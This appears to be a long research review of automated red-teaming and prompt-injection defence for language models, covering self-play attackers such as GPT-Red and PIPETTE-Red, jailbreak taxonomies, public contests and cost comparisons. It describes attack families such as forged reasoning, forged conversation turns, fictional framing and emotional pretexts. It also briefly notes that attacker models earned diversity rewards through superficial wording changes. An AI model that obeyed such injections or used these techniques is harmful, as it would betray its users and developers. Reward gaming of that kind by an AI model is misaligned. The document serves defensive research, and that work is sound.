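Active Attacks alternates between training the attacker and training the target. GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which the attacker and its targets train at the same time. In each iteration, the system chooses a task and a target, gives the attacker a goal such as leaking private data, and fixes where the attacker can plant text. The attacker can test drafts on the target before submitting a final attack. It earns nothing if that attack breaks the rules, for example by changing text that a real attacker couldn't reach. Otherwise, the attacker earns reward for succeeding, and the target earns reward for resisting and finishing its original task. Reinforcement learning then updates both.

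Given its scale, similar to the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's production models, Wallace and colleagues describe this as the largest published safety training run.

In smaller experiments, a target that had to follow its developer's rules was trained on the attacks found. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a working strategy, fell as the target learned to resist it, and rose again with the next strategy. Plain attempts to override the developer's instructions appeared early. More complex attacks emerged later, including planted text that imitates the target's own reasoning.

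An attacker trained against a changing target could adapt to the latest version and lose the strategies that worked on earlier ones. Wallace and colleagues checked for this by testing saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the target. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones, against both old and new versions of the target. By contrast, attackers trained against a fixed target did well mainly against that target and were more likely to end up using only a few strategies.

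The team also compared three ways of producing attacks to train a target: a fixed language model instructed to attack, the same kind of model that could also test its drafts on the target, and an attacker trained by self-play. Robustness to held-out attacks improved fastest and ended highest with self-play. A fixed attacker can also supply new prompts throughout training, which suggests that the volume of prompts alone does not explain the difference.

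### One target or many

In preliminary self-play with a single target, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks, even though the target was learning too. Wallace and colleagues found that training against many targets, especially ones that resist different types of attack, reduced this narrowing.

Adding targets can keep an attacker from collapsing onto one method, but only if no single method works on all of them. Suppose method A breaks only target 1 and method B breaks only target 2. An attacker that faces both targets equally often and always uses A earns reward at most half the time, so it gains by learning to recognise target 2 and using B there. If a method C breaks both targets, the attacker can still collapse onto C.

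To test whether GPT-Red adapts to each target, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of it against nine fixed models. They then tried the attacks that had worked on each model against the other eight. Many worked less well there, so GPT-Red had learned something specific about each model. This is good evidence of adaptation but weaker evidence that the attacks span many families, because two attacks from the same family can also fail to transfer if their details suit different models. The team judges the attacks to be diverse mainly from reading them and doesn't give a count of families.

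### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its production model GPT-5.6 with reinforcement learning. For one test, the team ranked attacks by how often they had succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for evaluation. They also held out one dataset from each broad type of task and all tasks involving coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests and 89% in the best case.

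When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in a repeat of the scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection competition, its average success rate across attempts was below 4%. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack in the competition's dataset. One attack was recorded as a success, but inspection showed that this was a grading error. Resistance to a set of attacks that imitate the target's reasoning rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

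These are large improvements, and the results on held-out tasks show that the model learned more than a list of known prompts. GPT-Red's contribution is harder to determine because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in many other ways, and OpenAI had used attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2. Many of the test attacks came from GPT-Red, so they don't cover attack families it never uses. People wrote the competition attacks for earlier models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

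The results also don't measure the return on volume as defined above. Measuring it would require training versions of GPT-5.6 on different amounts of GPT-Red's output and comparing their robustness.

### PIPETTE: when the larger collection gave less protection

The *PIPETTE* study by He and colleagues comes closer to measuring that return. Each of its tasks pairs a user's legitimate request with an injected request that the attacker wants the agent to carry out. The two collections compared earlier came from training PISmith and RL-Hammer each on 560 of these pairs for 250 steps against the agent Qwen3-4B. PISmith produced 7,132 successful attacks and succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs, while RL-Hammer produced 4,282 and succeeded on 33.39%.

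He and colleagues then trained copies of the agent on each collection, using two methods. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries each task and earns reward if it finishes the user's request without carrying out the injected one. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitates the actions the original agent took when there was no injection. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, for which the two collections were closer in size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks.

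The final test used 40 different task pairs, chosen for their vulnerability, and three attacks that had played no part in training. ChatInject inserts ready-made text that forges the structure of a conversation. The other two, a tree search and a genetic search, rewrite an injection up to about 250 times per task in response to the agent's behaviour. The worst-case ASR is the share of pairs broken by the most successful of the three:

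| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer collection | PISmith collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% |

The larger collection did better only for Qwen3-4B with supervised fine-tuning. Each task pair counts for 2.5 percentage points, so three of the four differences are only one or two pairs. The fourth is eight pairs, or 20 points. If the two tests were independent samples, the standard error of that difference would be about 11 points, so the difference would be a little under two standard errors.

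The training method affected Qwen3-4B more than the choice of attack collection did. After training on PISmith's attacks, worst-case ASR was 47.5% with reinforcement learning and 12.5% with supervised fine-tuning. But supervised fine-tuning also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 62% to 54%, while reinforcement learning reduced it to 61%.

A difference in usefulness may also explain part of the 20-point gap. After reinforcement learning, the agent trained on RL-Hammer's attacks completed 55% of ordinary tasks, six points less than the agent trained on PISmith's. An agent that completes fewer of its user's tasks may also carry out fewer injected ones because it does less overall.

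RL-Hammer generated about 32,000 prompts over the full run (128 per step) and PISmith about 16,000 (64 per step), yet RL-Hammer's collection of successful attacks was smaller and apparently better. PISmith's weaker result is evidence against judging a collection by its number of successes, but it doesn't show that generating more prompts is harmful.

### The explainability score

He and colleagues suspected that PISmith had mostly applied a few strategies to more tasks. PISmith and RL-Hammer both already had incentives to vary their wording rather than their strategies. PISmith's bonus for varied text shrinks once the attacker succeeds often enough. RL-Hammer can reward differences in word sequences or embeddings, but its developers reported that the attacker earned these rewards with superficial changes.

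To look past wording, the team had a language model read each successful injection and explain, without mentioning the specific task, how it redirected the agent. One explanation might be that the text pretends the user's task is already complete. The system turns each explanation into an embedding x and builds a dictionary D of 32 basic strategies. It then describes a new explanation as a combination of these strategies by choosing weights γ that minimise:

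½ × ‖x − Dγ‖² + λ × Σ |γᵢ|

The first part measures how far the combination is from the explanation. The second part penalises large weights, which favours combinations of only a few strategies.

A second language model rates from 1 to 5 how completely the five strategies with the largest weights account for the new injection. The explainability score is this rating, rescaled from 0 to 1 and averaged over the injection's explanations. A score near 0 means that known strategies explain almost none of the injection.

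The rating is strict enough that an injection can score 0, the same as one with nothing familiar in it, even when the dictionary covers most of its components. The model gives each critical component of an injection a weight of 2 and each minor component a weight of 1. Suppose an injection has two critical components and one minor one, and the dictionary covers everything except one critical component. It covers 3/5 of the total weight, which earns a rating of 2, but the missing critical component lowers the rating to 1, so the injection scores 0.

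He et al. used the score to plot a kind of discovery curve. After every 25 training steps, they built a dictionary from all the successful attacks so far and measured how well it explained the unseen ChatInject attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off early, at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's score stayed level or fell after the first two dictionaries, which covered the first 50 of 250 steps, so most of its later successes did not improve its coverage of ChatInject.

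This fits the idea that the attacker repeats strategies, but the curve doesn't measure the number of strategies. A collection that only grows can't lose a strategy, so a falling score must come from how the system builds or grades the dictionary. He et al. suggest that frequent strategies crowd out rare ones. If so, the score could also stay flat while the attacker is still finding rare strategies. ChatInject is only one kind of attack, and nobody has checked the ratings against human judgement.

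### Rewarding strategies that the dictionary can't explain

He and colleagues then trained their own attacker, PIPETTE-Red, with an extra reward for strategy coverage:

coverage reward = success × (1 − explainability score)

Success is 1 or 0, so a strange injection that fails earns nothing. A successful injection earns 1 minus its score from this term, where the score is how fully the dictionary explains it. The attacker still gets the ordinary reward for success, so repeating a strategy remains worthwhile, but a new strategy that works earns more. Adding padding or synonyms to an injection should earn little extra, because the score depends on an explanation of how the attack works.

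The system rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps. It keeps the earlier explanations, so the attacker can't get the full bonus again by returning to an old strategy. It adds new explanations only from attacks that score below 0.5, so that copies don't fill the dictionary. Between rebuilds, the attacker can still get the bonus repeatedly for the same new strategy.

PIPETTE-Red broke the most training pairs and collected the most attacks. It also gave the lowest worst-case ASR in all four settings:

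| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs broken | 70.54% | 41.07% |
| Successful attacks collected | 8,299 | 2,112 |
| Worst-case ASR after reinforcement learning | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Worst-case ASR after supervised fine-tuning | 2.5% | 5.0% |

Its dictionaries also explained ChatInject much better, with scores of about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-3.1-8B. The largest collection thus gave the best protection. It beat the better of the two older collections by only three to six task pairs in each comparison, but it did so in all four, which makes this result more convincing than PISmith's single large deficit.

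The coverage reward may not explain all of the gain in robustness. PIPETTE-Red attacked 12 task pairs per step, while the other two attackers attacked four. Over 250 steps, that is enough to attack each of the 560 pairs more than five times on average, compared with fewer than two for the others. Wider coverage of tasks could have improved the training set even if the strategies had stayed the same. He and colleagues acknowledge this difference in sampling and that they haven't shown low strategy coverage to be the only cause of weak robustness.

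### Turning attacks into robustness

A varied collection still needs a training method that doesn't make the agent refuse or abandon its work. PIPETTE's method first teaches the agent to ask whether the latest material it read contains instructions, and whether each planned action serves the user's request. During reinforcement learning, it also rewards or penalises individual tokens:

token reward = log (probability if told to ignore the injection / probability if told to follow it)

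A token that is more likely when the agent ignores the injection gets a positive value. The agent therefore learns which parts of its response went wrong, instead of getting a single score for the whole task.

When this method used PIPETTE-Red's attacks, Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original agent's 62%. The genetic search, the stronger of the two adaptive attacks, then became much less successful against three other agents. Its ASR over the 40 pairs fell from 17.5% to 2.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B, and from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B. He and colleagues caution that an attack with a larger budget could do better, as the search used an attacker with only 4 billion parameters.

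### Why co-training sometimes fails to widen the search

The results from Active Attacks and PIPETTE suggest that extra attacks add robustness when they expose new kinds of failure. GPT-Red suggests that generating more attacks can also keep adding robustness if the attacker and target improve together, because each improvement to the target changes which attacks work, although training both doesn't guarantee continued gains.

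In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train attackers with 7 and 14 billion parameters in alternation with a target of 7 billion. The targets reached competitive scores on standard safety tests, but the attackers' attacks still tended to become less varied, and two recent techniques for preventing this did not solve the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that the targets may therefore be less robust to unfamiliar attacks, a weakness that good scores on standard tests could hide.

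Tava likewise found that training the target delayed the attacker's narrowing but didn't prevent it. The delay held when comparing equally successful attackers. At points where 40–50% of test attacks succeeded, the attacker facing a changing target kept an average of 93% of its original embedding distance, compared with 68% for the one facing a fixed target. Once more than 70% succeeded, the figures were 55% and 51%. The comparison at 40–50% success is based on only a few points, so the exact gap there is uncertain.

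The target in Tava's experiment never became resistant to the attacks, so the experiment only seems to contradict GPT-Red's. Each update used at most 64 successful attacks and took about 12 training steps. By the later updates, the target had learned to favour refusal in all the final training examples that Tava checked. Yet new attacks still succeeded 57–65% of the time at the end, about as often as against the target that received no updates (51–67%). In Tava's three earlier runs, the median success rate of training attacks rose from 4% to 40% despite 12 target updates in each run.

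Attacks that resembled earlier successes also kept their advantage, with a lead of 14 percentage points just after a target update and 13 when the target had not changed. This resembles the case where training lowers method A's success rate from 30% to 25% and the attacker has no reason to switch to B. Tava notes that the experiment can't show what more extensive target training would do.

The number of targets is another likely reason for the different results. Tava used one target, and OpenAI's own attackers often collapsed when they had only one. The two sets of experiments also differ in many other ways, including model size and the attacker's ability to test its drafts, so nobody can yet say which difference matters most.

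They also measure different things. Tava measures the spread of attacks at one moment, while a developer who keeps every successful attack cares about all the families found over the whole run. An attacker that uses one family at a time could look collapsed at every check and still find ten families, if the target learned to resist each in turn. Active Attacks relies on this movement between families when it combines the results of several rounds. GPT-Red's rising and falling success rate suggests a similar sequence, but only a count of families over the run would show how many it found.

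Progress can also stall if the target becomes too strong, because an attacker that never succeeds gets no reward and has nothing to learn from. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained the attacker alone so that the target wouldn't dominate. They trained the target only once, and they suspect that a new attacker starting from the original model might succeed too rarely against the hardened target to begin a second round. With only one round, they also couldn't find weaknesses that exist only in the hardened target.

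## Where new attack families come from

When retraining the target stops an attacker's old methods from working, the attacker needs a new one. It may already be able to write one, given more attempts or more training, or it may build one from methods that people have already described. Otherwise someone has to supply one from outside, for example from a research paper or a contest entry.

### New combinations and new components

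The earlier recipe prompts show the difference between a new combination and a new component. Suppose a tester knows two methods, wrapping a request in fiction and asking for a translation. A prompt that asks for a story, written in French, in which a chef reveals the recipe combines the two. The prompt "my son has a nut allergy, so I need to know what's in it" adds a new component, because it gives the model a reason to answer, which neither method does. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which sets out a way to compare models' resistance to attack, calls components "primitives" and combinations "composites".

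With 34 known techniques there are 561 pairs and 5,984 triples, so an attack that uses up to three techniques can take 6,579 forms. A 35th technique adds 596 more. A generator could therefore keep producing new combinations for a very long time without finding a new technique.

Whether a combination counts as a new family depends on the counting rule. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an injection by four parts: how it breaks out of its context, what kind of privilege it gains, what request it contains and how the result gets back to the attacker. Changing any one of these makes a different technique, even if every part is familiar, but rewording alone does not.

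*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, has much stricter criteria for a new class of attack. The class must work through a mechanism that no existing class covers, must not be expressible as a technique within an existing class, must recur in at least three independent public sources, and must call for a different kind of defence. Because of the third condition, a completely new method can't count as a new class when it is first discovered.

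### Explaining later attacks with earlier ones

Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2025) tested how much is really new in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*. Their hypothesis is that new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills from earlier ones. They took 32 attack papers published over two years, used an automated pipeline to extract the skills behind each attack, and compressed these into a smaller dictionary of components. They then tried to explain attacks that had played no part in building the dictionary as combinations of a few of its entries. (The explainability score in the *PIPETTE* study applies much the same idea to injections.)

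The explanations of unseen attacks improved steadily as the dictionary covered more skills. Dabas and colleagues also found that training models on varied combinations of these skills made the models more robust to unseen attacks. They concluded that covering more skills matters as well as adding more data.

If a curve like this levelled off near its maximum, it would show that the later attacks in the collection contained little that the earlier ones lacked, so adding more old attacks to the dictionary would help little. New components could still be appearing without lowering the average much. For example, a dictionary that fully explains 19 new attacks and explains nothing about a twentieth has an average score of 0.95, even though the twentieth may matter most.

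A plateau well below the maximum would be harder to interpret. The unexplained part could consist of new components, or the dictionary could be too small to hold all the old ones. The plateau's height also depends on how broadly the entries are worded. An entry as vague as "changes the context of the request" would cover both the story and the allergy. Researchers also read one another's papers, so published attacks probably overlap more than attacks by people working independently.

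Damianakis and Psounis ran a broader check by comparing a taxonomy of six classes and 34 techniques with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier taxonomies and label schemes. The six classes correspond to what an attacker can change while the request stays the same: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how readable it is to a filter, the reason to comply, the situation, and the form of the reply. Of the 1,488 categories, 779 fitted at least one class, 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal, and none required a seventh class.

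This is decent evidence that published attacks draw on a limited set of mechanisms, but the six classes are very broad. The first, "plain command", is also the default for any text that passes no other test, so an annotator could file a truly new method there without noticing anything unusual. Damianakis and Psounis call the result evidence rather than proof.

### Recombining known attacks

Most attacks already combine techniques. In 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks, Damianakis and Psounis found a median of three techniques per template, drawn from two classes. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) labelled jailbreak conversations by technique and gave most of them more than one label. Combining techniques is common, but we need an experiment to show whether it works better than using one.

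*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu et al., 2026) turned 47 published jailbreak methods into programs that an AI agent could run and edit. The agent revised single methods, merged pairs, or invented a method without being assigned one to start from. A new method survived only if it did better than a comparable existing method on 50 harmful requests and four target models. The agent produced 47 revisions, 15 combinations and 10 inventions, and 65 of these 72 survived.

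Revision alone raised the average attack success rate, here the share of requests for which a method succeeded, from 18.8% to 47.3%. A method that has stopped working may therefore need revision rather than replacement. Methods that combined two others beat the better of the two by 10.7 percentage points on average.

Ma and colleagues then tried the best of each kind on 50 new requests, using the same four models and three others. Averaging their results gives:

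| Methods tested | ASR during development | ASR on new requests, all seven models | ASR on new requests, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five originals | 50.2% | 38.5% | 46.0% |
| Five revisions | 85.1% | 73.4% | 57.6% |
| Three combinations | 97.7% | 85.0% | 47.3% |
| Three inventions | 97.2% | 72.2% | 23.3% |

The combinations and inventions looked equally good during development, but the combinations did better afterwards. The inventions did worse than the originals on Gemini, which the agent had never attacked. This may be because the agent fitted its inventions closely to the four models it practised on, while the older methods had already worked on other models. Three methods per group are too few to be confident about this.

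It's also unclear how new the invented methods were. Ma and colleagues broke the 65 surviving methods down into 364 distinct mechanisms, following the approach of Dabas and colleagues, and found that many mechanisms were reused, including in the invented methods. They don't report how many of the 364 were missing from the original 47 methods, so we can't tell how many were new. The most reused mechanisms did not consistently appear in the strongest attacks, so a system that kept only those mechanisms could lose useful ones.

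### Tactics from real conversations

A tester can also collect new components from users. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) searched logs of real chatbot conversations for jailbreak attempts and grouped the tactics it found into about 5,700 clusters. The system then picked tactics at random and prompted an attacker model to combine them.

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random choice with a learned one. It uses 13,311 tactics and 50,500 harmful requests from WildTeaming. Each instruction combines one request with two tactics, which gives more than 8 trillion possible instructions. In each round, a small neural network scores 500 randomly drawn candidates and picks one. The attacker writes a prompt from it, and the network learns from the result. The network's inputs are embeddings, so a success with one tactic also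 raises the scores of similar tactics. The system never reuses a combination that has succeeded.

They compared random choice with a cautious version of the network, which explores more, and an aggressive one, which sticks more closely to what has worked. Each made 10,000 attempts with one tactic at a time. Against Llama 3.3 70B the results were:

| Choice of tactics | Successful attacks | Different tactics among them | Average similarity of successful attacks |
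|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,830 | 1,696 | 0.266 |
| Cautious network | 2,465 | 2,136 | 0.269 |
| Aggressive network | 5,579 | 3,435 | 0.353 |

The aggressive version tripled the number of successes and doubled the number of tactics, but its attacks were more alike. The cautious version gained less and lost almost no variety. The training also carried over to another model to some extent. After training against Mistral 7B, the aggressive version succeeded in 25.4% of attempts on Llama 3 70B without further training, compared with 8.8% for random choice.

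Tactics count as different here if they are separate entries in the list, and many entries are near-copies. Zymet and colleagues clustered the tactics that the cautious version had used successfully against Llama 3 70B and identified nine families, including fictional framing, role play and obfuscation. The number of possible combinations was enormous, but the successes came from only these few families, at least on that target and with that way of clustering.

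The network is limited to 13,311 tactics and can't add new ones. Zymet and colleagues acknowledge that systems that develop tactics by trial and error may find undocumented ones, but note that one such system found only a few dozen over many trials. Their own method makes better use of what people have already contributed, which helps developers who want to be sure they cover known attacks.

### A library that reads research papers

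*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for outside methods. One agent searches an academic database for recent papers on jailbreaks and scores them for novelty and reported success. It proposes attacks taken directly from the papers and new attacks that combine their principles. It then writes code for each proposal and tests it on a sample of harmful requests. If the ASR is below 30%, the agent reworks the code before adding the attack to the library. A second agent chooses which attacks to use on each request, using a record of which ones have worked, alone or together.

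The library began with four attacks designed by people and grew by eight. Some of the eight, such as rewriting a request in the past tense, came from published work. The agent itself proposed others, which were based on logic puzzles and obscure cultural references.

On Llama 3.1 70B, the full library had an attack success rate (ASR) of 82%, though the text gives 86% in one place. The eight added attacks alone reached 78%, and the original four human-designed attacks reached 75%. The additions could therefore replace the originals, but the two sets together did only a little better than either alone. The comparison groups attacks copied from papers with those the agent proposed, so it can't show how much the agent's own ideas contributed. The ASR also doesn't show how many attack families worked.

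The benefit was easier to see on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tougher model. The full system succeeded on 28% of requests, while one of the original four attacks, an expert-written jailbreak, succeeded on 14% when used alone.

### What people find in public contests

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest, with $40,000 in prizes, that produced a large set of human attacks on agents. Participants tried to make an agent do something harmful by using indirect injections, and in most scenarios the agent's final answer also had to conceal what it had done. Excluding exact duplicates, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

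Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks into 27 strategies. A language model first described the strategies in each submission, producing over 150,000 descriptions, and a program grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters. Another model and the team then reduced the clusters to 27. The number of strategies found in the contest therefore depends on where the team stopped merging.

For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. A participant who changed one word of a working attack and used it again added another success, so this growth doesn't show whether the discovery of new families slowed. A plot of strategies against attempts would have shown that, but the paper doesn't include one. On several models, the curve of successes got steeper somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found an effective strategy and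 then reused it.

The most reusable attacks came from very few people. The team looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across scenarios and models. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group, which presented the situation as a simulation with a control panel and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Each of the next three groups also came from a single participant. A contest may therefore be useful more because an entrant might have an unusual idea than because it produces hundreds of thousands of attempts. But some participants may have brought templates they already knew, so a contest entry is not always a new discovery.

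The choice of target also matters. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, while none of those collected against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Testers who attack an easy target may find many successful attacks but learn little about a harder one.

Damianakis and Psounis studied another contest, LLMail-Inject, in which people attacked a simulated email assistant protected by working defences. They labelled 4,000 of its attack templates and compared them with the benchmark templates. Disguised or encoded text appeared in 69% of the contest templates and 5% of the benchmark ones. Text made to look as if it came from a trusted source appeared in 76% of the contest templates and 35% of the benchmark ones. The contest templates fit the six known classes, but in very different proportions, so a generator that starts from the benchmarks would seldom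 try the attacks contestants used most. Only about 2% of the contest's submissions achieved their goal, though, and the percentages measure how often people tried each kind of attack, not how well it worked.

### Manual and automated attempts on the same challenges

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) compares manual and automated attacks using records from Crucible, a public site where people try to extract secrets from protected models. The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users eventually solved 69.5% of the challenges they attempted with some automation and 47.6% of those they attempted by hand. Fully automated efforts solved 76.9%, and efforts that mixed manual and automated work solved 63.1%.

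These rates are weak evidence about which approach produces better ideas. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, and manual sessions averaged 8. If every attempt had a 2% chance of success, about the average for the whole site, eight attempts would solve a challenge 15% of the time and 472 would almost always solve it. Someone who typed three prompts and lost interest also counts as a manual failure. Mulla and colleagues point out that people tend to write a program only after manual attempts have failed, so the two groups aren't similar.

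Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. On "turtle", for example, 75% of users succeeded with automation and 8% by hand. Manual work did better on the other five, including "librarian", where 41% succeeded by hand and 25% with automation. Both automated figures seem to rest on about four users. Mulla and colleagues conclude that automation is best at systematic exploration and pattern matching, and that people sometimes do better where a challenge needs creative reasoning. For example, one program got a hidden database table on its 614th attempt, after hundreds of small variations, while one person got a secret on the 12th attempt by disguising the request as a guessing game.

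The evidence on speed is confusing. The median solution took 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, a ratio of nearly eight, but the paper gives the ratio as 5.2. It also reports that people were faster on the systematic challenges, the opposite of what its general conclusion suggests. Easy challenges probably explain much of the manual lead, since people have little reason to write a program for a problem they can solve in two minutes.

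Automation on Crucible also usually began with a human idea. In more than half of the cases involving automation, the user had also worked on the challenge by hand. The program then varied a method the person may have chosen, so its success doesn't show that a program can find a new attack family.

### Can trained attackers find methods that people haven't?

Until recently, most researchers would have said that people were better than automated systems at finding new attack methods. In an account of its testing around the time of the o1 models, OpenAI wrote that automated systems often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that didn't work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which included its own human contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, stated that people consistently outperformed automated methods in evaluations of leading models, especially against changing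 defences.

That claim is about overall success, and GPT-Red has since beaten human testers on a set of contest scenarios. The narrower claim, that people find attack families that automation misses, is harder to dismiss because a program's output doesn't show which kinds of attack it never writes. The contest results fit this claim, but none of these studies compared the families found by people and by a strong trained attacker on the same targets.

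Evidence that automated attackers can find new attack families comes mainly from OpenAI. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that an attacker trained by reinforcement learning found strategies absent from both the company's human red-teaming campaign and outside reports. OpenAI updated the browser agent's defences after automated testing found a new class of attacks. The attacker could rehearse each injection on a simulated copy of the agent and read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see, so part of its advantage over people may be better access. OpenAI didn't list the strategies, so nobody outside the company can check how different they were.

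The only named example shows how hard it is to establish novelty. OpenAI announced GPT-Red in July 2026 and credited an early version with finding a "novel class" of direct injection called Fake Chain-of-Thought, in which the attacker's text imitates the model's own reasoning. But "Fake Chain of Thought" is among the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified in people's attacks. The contestants used it 13,878 times, and its 4.3% success rate was the highest of the 27.

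OpenAI doesn't say when its attacker first found the method, so it's unclear who found it first. The two discoveries may not have been independent, since OpenAI helped design the contest and received the attacks on its own models. Forged reasoning isn't a new class under Damianakis and Psounis's rules, because they count it as a kind of fabricated conversation turn, a technique they already list under imitating a trusted source.

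I would still count this in favour of trained attackers.

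## What different methods find for the same budget

A trained attacker may find attacks that a cheaper system misses, but training it adds an upfront cost. A developer choosing between the two needs to know how many distinct failures each finds for the same budget, which depends on what the budget includes.

### Ways to count the budget

| Budget | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
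| Target queries | Replies requested from the target | Work by the attacker and the judge |
| Attacker tokens | Text the attacker model reads and writes | Work by the target and the judge, and training |
| Total compute | Calculations by every model involved, including training | People's time |
| Money | Model fees, hardware and wages | Limits that money can't lift, such as caps on queries |
| Human review | Time people spend checking reported failures | All the machine work |

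Methods differ widely on these measures. *OpenRT* (2026), a toolkit for running many attacks, reports that the simplest attacks on GPT-5.2 used fewer than 200,000 tokens in total, while GPTFuzzer, which keeps rewriting a pool of prompts, used about 9.4 million.

Human review can be the scarcest of the five, because many of the failures a search reports may be false. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) compares ways to spend three minutes searching for attacks on an AI agent. One elaborate search reported 26 findings, but only five were real, all of the same type. Three simpler one-minute searches together reported seven findings, and three were real, covering two types. The single search found more real attacks, but a reviewer had to read 26 reports per type of attack, compared with 3.5 for the short searches. The counts are far too small to show which approach is better in general.

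### How the ranking changes

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 jailbreaking methods, giving each the same number of target queries per harmful request. One of them, TAP, uses an attacker model to refine several versions of a prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B with five queries, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests, compared with 43.5% for random variation of the text. With 100 queries, random variation did better, succeeding on 96.0% compared with 91.5% for TAP.

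Counting only target queries also makes a method look more efficient if it does much of its work with other models. ReNeLLM had the highest average attack success rate (ASR) across five targets, at 98.7%, and needed only 3.9 target queries per request. But before it sends a prompt, its attacker model may rewrite the text many times until an internal check accepts it. He and colleagues found that no method with an attacker model used both few target queries and few attacker calls. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ranks attacks by tokens per query and places ReNeLLM among the more efficient ones, so how efficient the method looks depends on the unit.

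Total compute puts all the models on one scale. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, estimate it with a standard approximation:

operations for one pass through a model ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

One study compared three attacks on Qwen2.5-7B. The first picks from eight ready-made ways to disguise a request, the second (PAIR) has an attacker model rewrite the prompt after each failure, and the third (GCG) uses the target's internal gradients to optimise a string of characters. After ten tries, PAIR had succeeded on 97% of requests and the disguises on 94%. But to succeed on half the requests, the disguises needed an average of 22.8 trillion operations per request, PAIR 38.9 trillion and GCG 399.7 trillion.

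These totals probably leave out some of the computation used for judging. The judge has 8 billion parameters and processes about 2,000 tokens per verdict, so by the formula each verdict takes about 32 trillion operations, more than the total for the disguises. Including the missing computation could change the gap between the methods.

The unit used to measure the budget can change the best way to run a single method. If the budget is counted in replies, generating one reply to each varied copy of a request works best. Biroli calculates that if the budget is measured in compute, and reading a new copy takes as much compute as generating a reply, about four replies per copy is best in one fitted case.

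None of these comparisons counts distinct failures. In *Fair ASR*, CodeAttack, a set of eight hand-written templates, succeeded on an average of 90.7% of requests, more than most of the automated methods. All eight templates hide the request in code, so a tester who counts broad attack families might record their successes as a single failure.

### Spreading the cost of set-up

Some systems do most of their work before the test begins. Zhou and colleagues report this set-up work separately, measured in calls to any language model, for AutoRedTeamer, the system that builds attacks from research papers, and for four others. The last column below shows the calls for each request plus an equal share of the set-up calls, divided among the 240 harmful requests in the test. The target is Llama 3.1 70B.

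| System | ASR | Calls per request | Set-up calls | Calls per request, with set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRedTeamer | 82% | 14 | 82 | 14 |
| PAIR | 60% | 26 | none listed | 26 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 18% | 4 | 6,000 | 29 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67% | 8 | 60,000 | 258 |
| TAP | 60% | 762 | none listed | 762 |

Rainbow Teaming and AutoDAN-Turbo appear to use the fewest calls per request if set-up is left out of the count. When set-up is included, AutoRedTeamer uses the fewest and AutoDAN-Turbo uses 18 times as many. But in a test of more than about 10,000 requests, AutoDAN-Turbo would use fewer calls per request than AutoRedTeamer, as long as its library of strategies kept working.

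Zhou and colleagues say that AutoRedTeamer reduces computing costs by 46%. This figure seems to measure the number of calls, since AutoRedTeamer's 14 calls are 46% fewer than PAIR's 26, but calls to different models can use very different amounts of computing power. AutoRedTeamer's 82 set-up calls also don't include the work of the researchers whose papers it reads.

Many comparisons fix the budget for using an attack but not for discovering it. *Agent Hacks Agents* limits every method to 500,000 input tokens, 50,000 output tokens and ten minutes per attack. Its method raised the average ASR on held-out tasks from 32.8% to 47.0%. However, each method searched for attacks until it met its own stopping condition, so the study reports the number of discovery queries separately.

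### Unique attacks from 1,024 prompts

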